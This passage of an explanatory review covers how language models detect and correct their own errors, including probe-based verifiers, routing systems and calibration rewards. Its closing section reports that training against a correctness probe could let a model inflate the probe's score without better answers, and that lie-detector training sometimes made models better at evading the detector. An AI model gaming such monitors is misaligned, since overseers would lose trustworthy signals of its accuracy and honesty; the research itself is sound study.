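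The order of the layers helps explain this. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the matching heads are in the lower and middle layers, but a linear probe could read the correct sum only from the higher ones, so the check is over before the model has computed 13. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added the state from layer 22 to layer 1 at the next digit, accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points.

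The study used only sums of two single-digit numbers, and the researchers inserted the errors themselves. Larger models may check arithmetic differently, and Gemma's judgments on trivia can't depend on matching digits. But the result shows that producing an answer and checking one can rely on separate parts of a network, so improving one ability doesn't necessarily improve the other.

### What reasoning models changed

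Writing out intermediate steps could reduce this problem. Once a model has written "13", that result becomes an input token that every layer can use when the model processes the next token. Early layers then have access to the result without an intervention like that of Bertolazzi and colleagues, who copied a state from a late layer to an early one. Reasoning models can also revise their answers before giving a final one.

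Models seldom use the signal to correct an answer once they have reached one. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined how eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters solved mathematics problems, comparing each possible answer a model reached with the one before. Over 90% of the later answers confirmed the previous one, and for most models fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

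These figures understate self-correction in two ways. A model should confirm a correct first answer, so a high rate of confirmation partly reflects accuracy. The study also doesn't count mistakes that a model repairs before its first answer.

Kang and colleagues then trained two ordinary models on reasoning that continued for different lengths after the first answer. Models trained on examples with six attempts scored about 4 points higher than models trained on examples with one. Nearly all of the improvement (3.75 points) came from more accurate first answers, and only 0.3 points came from corrections to those answers. Training on examples with more checking seems to have made the models better at solving problems rather than at catching their own errors.

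The timing of a revision may also matter. *FoE* (2026) prompted reasoning models about an error near the start of their work. Within their first solution, the models corrected it 67.1% of the time, and in most other cases they only appeared to. In later solutions, false corrections and refusals were more common than real corrections. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, found a similar pattern in 6,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B at competition problems. Early, isolated changes of direction were often compatible with a right answer, while repeated changes late in the reasoning were more common in failed attempts.

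*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models rarely change approach and are generally less accurate when they do. The changes may not cause the lower accuracy, because a model may be more likely to try something else when it is already failing.

Some models are more accurate when they revise their answers. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason through hidden states instead of written text. On multiple-choice questions, one such model settled on an answer and later switched to another in 32% of cases, and its accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. The switch led to the right answer 52% of the time. In 72% of switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance, so the model seems to have started with a superficial match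 and then rejected it.

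## Training and building systems to act on the signal

Even when a model rarely acts on information about its own errors, engineers can add a separate program that reads the signal and decides whether to accept an answer, ask for another or hand the question to a person. This doesn't require changing the model. They can also train the model so that the confidence it reports is reliable enough to act on.

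### Retrying suspect sums

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) built a small but complete outside-reader system. They gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers, such as 327 + 471, and saved the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model writes its answer. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so the probes only had to predict the first digit of the result. That is enough to catch nearly every mistake, because all but one of the model's 3,329 errors on about 320,000 sums had a wrong first digit.

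In the later layers, the hidden states for different digits lie roughly around a circle. One of the probes therefore projects the hidden state onto a plane, measures its angle θ and converts the angle into a digit:

digit = 10 × θ / 2π

A half turn, for example, means 5. A probe that assumed the digits lay along a straight line failed.

The researchers trained one probe to predict the digit the model was about to write and another to predict the correct digit. In the last layers, each probe was right more than 90% of the time. The model got about half of the test sums wrong, so the second probe must have predicted the correct digit in roughly 80% or more of those cases.

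The probes depended on work the model had done after layer 5, although a probe could in principle have done the addition itself. Simple probes could already read the two numbers at layer 5, but no probe could predict the sum well until much later. Sun and colleagues think the later states contain partial, noisy information about the result rather than a clean copy of the right answer.

If the two probes disagree, the model is probably about to make a mistake. Most versions of this detector were more than 90% accurate, as was a small network trained to predict errors directly, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained only on bare sums were still about 85% accurate on word problems in which the model wrote each step as an equation. When the model reasoned in ordinary prose, the best detector was 72% accurate.

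In the last part of the system, when the detector flagged a step in a word problem, the software sent the model a message that the step looked suspicious and had it complete the same equation again. Among 685 steps, the detector flagged 178 wrong ones and 22 right ones. With the best wording of the message, the model corrected 21 of the flagged errors (11.8%) and made none of the right steps wrong. With a more forceful message, the model corrected 16 and made one right step wrong.

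This raised the share of correct steps by about 3 percentage points on a test set chosen to contain many errors. Normally, about 94% of the model's properly formatted steps were correct, so even a detector that caught every error would add only about 0.7 points at the same rate of repair.

On addition problems, the main obstacle was correcting errors rather than detecting them. A probe could usually recover the correct first digit from the model's hidden states, yet the model failed to fix about 88% of the errors it was told to redo. Evidently, warning the model that a step is wrong does not help it use the better information in those states.

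### Deciding when to correct and when to vote

A calculator can't solve harder problems, and the usual way to improve accuracy on them is to sample many answers and take a majority vote. In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) used hidden states to decide which problems need this extra sampling. Their verifier, LiLaVe, is a set of decision trees that scores the hidden states of an answer's last 16 tokens at five layers and averages the 80 scores. They trained it on answers from Llama 3.1 8B to 1,000 questions per benchmark.

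LiLaVe's AUROC was 0.78 to 0.93 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 0.60 to 0.79 for the model's own confidence ratings. A full-sized language model trained on more than 250,000 examples to judge answers scored 0.75 to 0.90, about the same as LiLaVe. With the hidden states already saved, LiLaVe scored 1,319 answers in 3.4 seconds on a laptop, while the larger judge took nearly 20 minutes on a graphics processor. The saving for a whole system is smaller, at most about half, because the model still has to write the answers.

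When the researchers asked Llama to correct every answer, accuracy fell by 15 to 30 percentage points. Their request said the solution was wrong, which must have led the model to abandon many right answers. When they asked for a correction only if LiLaVe's score was low, accuracy rose clearly on linear equations and on the harder of two sets of word problems, and slightly elsewhere. In terms of the revision formula, the verifier prevented most of the spoiled answers. The best cut-off for the score ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 across benchmarks, so a user would have to tune it for each kind of problem.

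Voting gave steadier results. Weighting each vote by LiLaVe's score beat plain majority voting on all four benchmarks, although on both sets of word problems the difference was slight and shrank as the number of samples grew. Choosing the answer with the highest score was worse than plain voting when there were many samples, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the verifier scores highly. The most efficient method accepted the first answer if its score was high and otherwise sampled more answers and took a vote. When few samples were allowed, this was more accurate than plain voting with the same number of samples.

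Little of this depends on a model having privileged knowledge of its own outputs. Piotrowski and colleagues ran Llama on answers generated by another model, Phi-3.5-mini, and applied Llama's verifier to Llama's hidden states. Its AUROC was 0.76 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 to 0.96 for a verifier applied to Phi's own hidden states. The practical advantage of using a model's own hidden states is that the model has already computed them.

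### When a small model should think, and when it should stop

Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, applied the same economy to small models that run on a laptop or a private server, where users may not want to send difficult questions to a larger model in the cloud. Their system uses one probe at the end of the prompt and another at the end of the answer. It tries the available ways of answering in order of cost:

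- If the pre-answer probe predicts that a method will fail, the system skips it.
- Otherwise the model answers, and the system accepts the answer if the post-answer probe gives it a high enough score.
- If the score is too low, the system tries the next method.
- If the last answer also scores too low, the system can refer the question to a person.

The researchers set the cut-offs by minimising a total cost:

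cost = wrong answers + λ × seconds taken + μ × questions referred

Here one second of waiting counts as λ wrong answers, and one referral counts as μ wrong answers. In the laptop setting, one percentage point of accuracy was worth 10 seconds per question.

In that setting, Qwen 3.5 4B could either answer directly or reason first. The table gives accuracy and average time per question, with no referrals, on two medical question sets (MedQA and MedMCQA) and one general reasoning set (BBH).

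| Method | MedQA | MedMCQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 78.8%, 10 s | 63.6%, 8 s | 82.2%, 6 s |
| Majority of three direct answers | 80.0%, 29 s | 64.6%, 23 s | 85.2%, 17 s |
| Always reason first | 86.2%, 81 s | 68.6%, 66 s | 90.6%, 45 s |
| HARISSA | 85.7%, 33 s | 68.5%, 38 s | 88.7%, 12 s |

HARISSA was 3.5 to 5.7 points more accurate than the majority vote and was also faster on BBH. It kept nearly all the benefit of reasoning while using it on only 29% of the MedQA questions. The time saved depends on the model, however. With Gemma 4, reasoning takes only 1.5 times as long as answering directly on MedQA, and HARISSA was only 1.1 times faster than always reasoning, averaged over the three tasks.

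On the laptop, HARISSA relied entirely on the post-answer probe, because tuning set the pre-answer cut-off to zero on every task. The post-answer probe had an AUROC of 0.83 on MedQA, compared with 0.63 for the pre-answer probe. The pre-answer probe became useful on a server with four sizes of Qwen, because it let HARISSA skip the smallest model, which got half of the MedQA questions wrong. HARISSA reached 81.8% accuracy there in 11.6 seconds, while two existing systems that always began with the smallest model reached about 69.5% in the same time. The largest model alone reached 88.4% but took 29.9 seconds.

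The laptop system avoided 32% of its wrong answers on MedQA by referring 8.7% of the questions to a person. That is nearly four times as many wrong answers as it would have avoided by referring questions at random.

### Rules built from a model's own ratings

A system can also act on the signal without reading hidden states. In Cao, Qin and colleagues' *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 rates its chance of success before trying a problem and its confidence after each attempt. A simple classifier, fitted to 100 other problems, turns the two ratings into a decision to stop or try again. For each new attempt, the model receives the earlier answers, their ratings and the reasons for those ratings, but not the earlier reasoning. If there are several attempts, a separate model call selects one without access to the ratings.

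The table compares this "harness" with other ways of spending computation on 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning.

| Method | Accuracy | Attempts per problem | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Critique and revise | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Four attempts, scored by a reward model | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, combined by a language model | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
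| Harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The harness was more accurate than four independent attempts and cost slightly more than half as much. Critique and revision improved accuracy less but cost less per point gained.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the ratings. On a separate sample of 100 problems, Claude scored 44.0% with one attempt and 47.0% with the harness. Retrying problems at random, with the same average number of attempts, gave 45.7%. The ratings therefore accounted for about one extra right answer, and the 95% confidence interval for the harness score ran from 37% to 57%. On the full set, accuracy rose most where Claude had rated its first attempt lowest, from 16% to 42%, and fell from 67% to 64% on its high-confidence answers. Useful ratings could produce this pattern, but low-rated problems also leave more room for extra attempts to help.

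Claude's ratings varied much more across problems (standard deviation 0.270) than across attempts at the same problem (typically 0.048), so Cao and colleagues hid the ratings from the model that made the final choice. The method also requires a suitable model, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6, of the nine tested, met all the study's standards for discrimination and calibration. Gemma 4's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.534, close to chance.

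### What models learn when they learn to predict their accuracy

If a model's ratings are poor, training can improve them, but the improvement may not be what it seems. The ten models that Yax and colleagues trained to forecast their own success answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without reasoning. The researchers measured two properties of each answer distribution. Accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Consistency was how strongly the probabilities favoured any one option:

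consistency = 1 − H / ln M

H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong, but its consistency is 0.88 in both cases. Confident errors therefore show whether a forecast tracks consistency or accuracy.

For each dataset, the researchers added a linear probe and adapters (small sets of extra weights) and trained both to predict the original model's accuracy from the question and options. They tested them on topics left out of training, such as philosophy or ophthalmology. The models' stated forecasts before training had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy, while the probe's forecasts after training had a correlation of 0.73. Some of this gain may come from using a probe instead of a verbal report.

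The scientific and medical forecasts followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence formed a U shape when plotted against accuracy, because it was high on questions the model got right and also on many where it consistently chose the same wrong option. Confidence never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, although accuracy often did.

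Arithmetic gave the opposite result: the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The held-out arithmetic topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, which closely resembles the training topics of harder multiplication and easy addition and subtraction. To test whether this similarity mattered, Yax and colleagues applied every trained model to every dataset. Models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Models trained on science or medicine followed consistency on every dataset.

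The same pattern appeared within datasets. The farther a test question was from its 100 nearest training questions, as measured by a text encoder, the closer the forecast came to consistency instead of accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions, the correlation was 0.49, so distance explained about a quarter of the variation. During training, the models learned to follow consistency early and learned the accuracy of individual training questions later. On science and medicine, what they learned later did not carry over to new topics.

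The model computes its output probabilities from the last layer's state, so a probe there could have predicted consistency just by recovering those probabilities. Yax and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network. Its forecasts still followed consistency, but most of the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic disappeared, as did the effect of distance.

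Yax and colleagues compare consistency to first-person knowledge, because the model can assess how settled its answer is on any topic. They compare accuracy to third-person knowledge, which an observer gains by watching someone succeed and fail. The arithmetic result may have a simpler explanation. The adapters change the network, and it may have learned from 108,000 practice questions to recognise right answers that the original model misses.

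The results on unfamiliar topics match Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of calibration and suggest that this kind of training is unlikely to teach a model to detect its self-consistent errors. However, the study tested only fairly small models on multiple-choice questions, and the trained networks could no longer answer questions.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning can train a model to answer and to rate its answer at the same time. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. After reasoning, the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

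reward = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while the same answer given with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Not every proper score has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so a model could earn more by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns 0.

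Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages. The table also shows average results on six other datasets.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
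| Same model, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Same model, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Same model, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA and greatly improved calibration. However, the probability of the answer, which requires no extra training, was slightly better than RLCR at separating right answers from wrong ones on that dataset. On the other datasets RLCR did best on every measure, though its calibration was still poor.

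The researchers had removed one or both of the passages needed to answer many of the HotpotQA questions. A model could therefore learn to lower its confidence when evidence was missing from the prompt, which requires no knowledge of its own reliability. This cue cannot explain the gains on datasets that supply no passages. In mathematics, RLCR combined with a short warm-up on written examples gave the best calibration, but the warm-up sharply reduced accuracy on other subjects.

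A calibration reward can also lower ECE without teaching a model to recognise its errors. When Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. Qwen3-8B had already gone through post-training, and it gave fewer than 5% of its answers a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. For each possible confidence value, the push that training gives to its logit is

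push = probability of stating the value × (its expected reward − average reward)

If the model states 30% confidence once in 1,000 answers, training's push towards or away from that value is at most 0.001. After training, the model's success rate was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

To address this, Wang and colleagues train the model on a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. If the model succeeds 40% of the time, right answers get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2, so the average is still 0.4. The model learns its reasoning only from the right answers. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning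 methods, this training improved calibration and discrimination, with similar accuracy.

Other researchers have changed what the reward applies to. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for correctness raised accuracy more than training on examples did, but left models highly overconfident. It proposes adjusting the probability of the token that states the decision. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) adds a confidence reward when training a small model that shares work with a larger one. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model states about its reasoning as well as its confidence in the answer.

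### Training against a probe

All these rewards depend on an answer key. A developer without one might instead reward the model whenever a correctness probe gives its answer a high score. The model could earn this reward by answering better or by shifting its hidden states in the direction the probe reads. If a shift moves the probe's raw score from −2 to 2, the estimated chance of being right rises from 12% to 88%, even if the answer stays the same. Lu's results also suggest that if the probe partly tracks how the model rates its own answer, the reward could train the model to rate its errors more highly.

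Researchers have measured this risk mainly for other kinds of behaviour. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes two earlier studies with different results. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy by penalising a probe's output during training. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training with a lie detector could make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector, depending on the training details.

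HARISSA provides the closest measurement for correctness, although its training used an answer key and did not reward high probe scores. Alkiek and colleagues fine-tuned their models to make correctness easier to read from the hidden states. On the laptop, this raised the post-answer probe's AUROC by 0.06 to 0.12 but changed the accuracy of each way of answering by no more than 1.7 points. The system as a whole made better decisions, even though the model itself hardly answered any better. A higher probe score after training therefore doesn't show that the answers have improved, so they still need to be graded.
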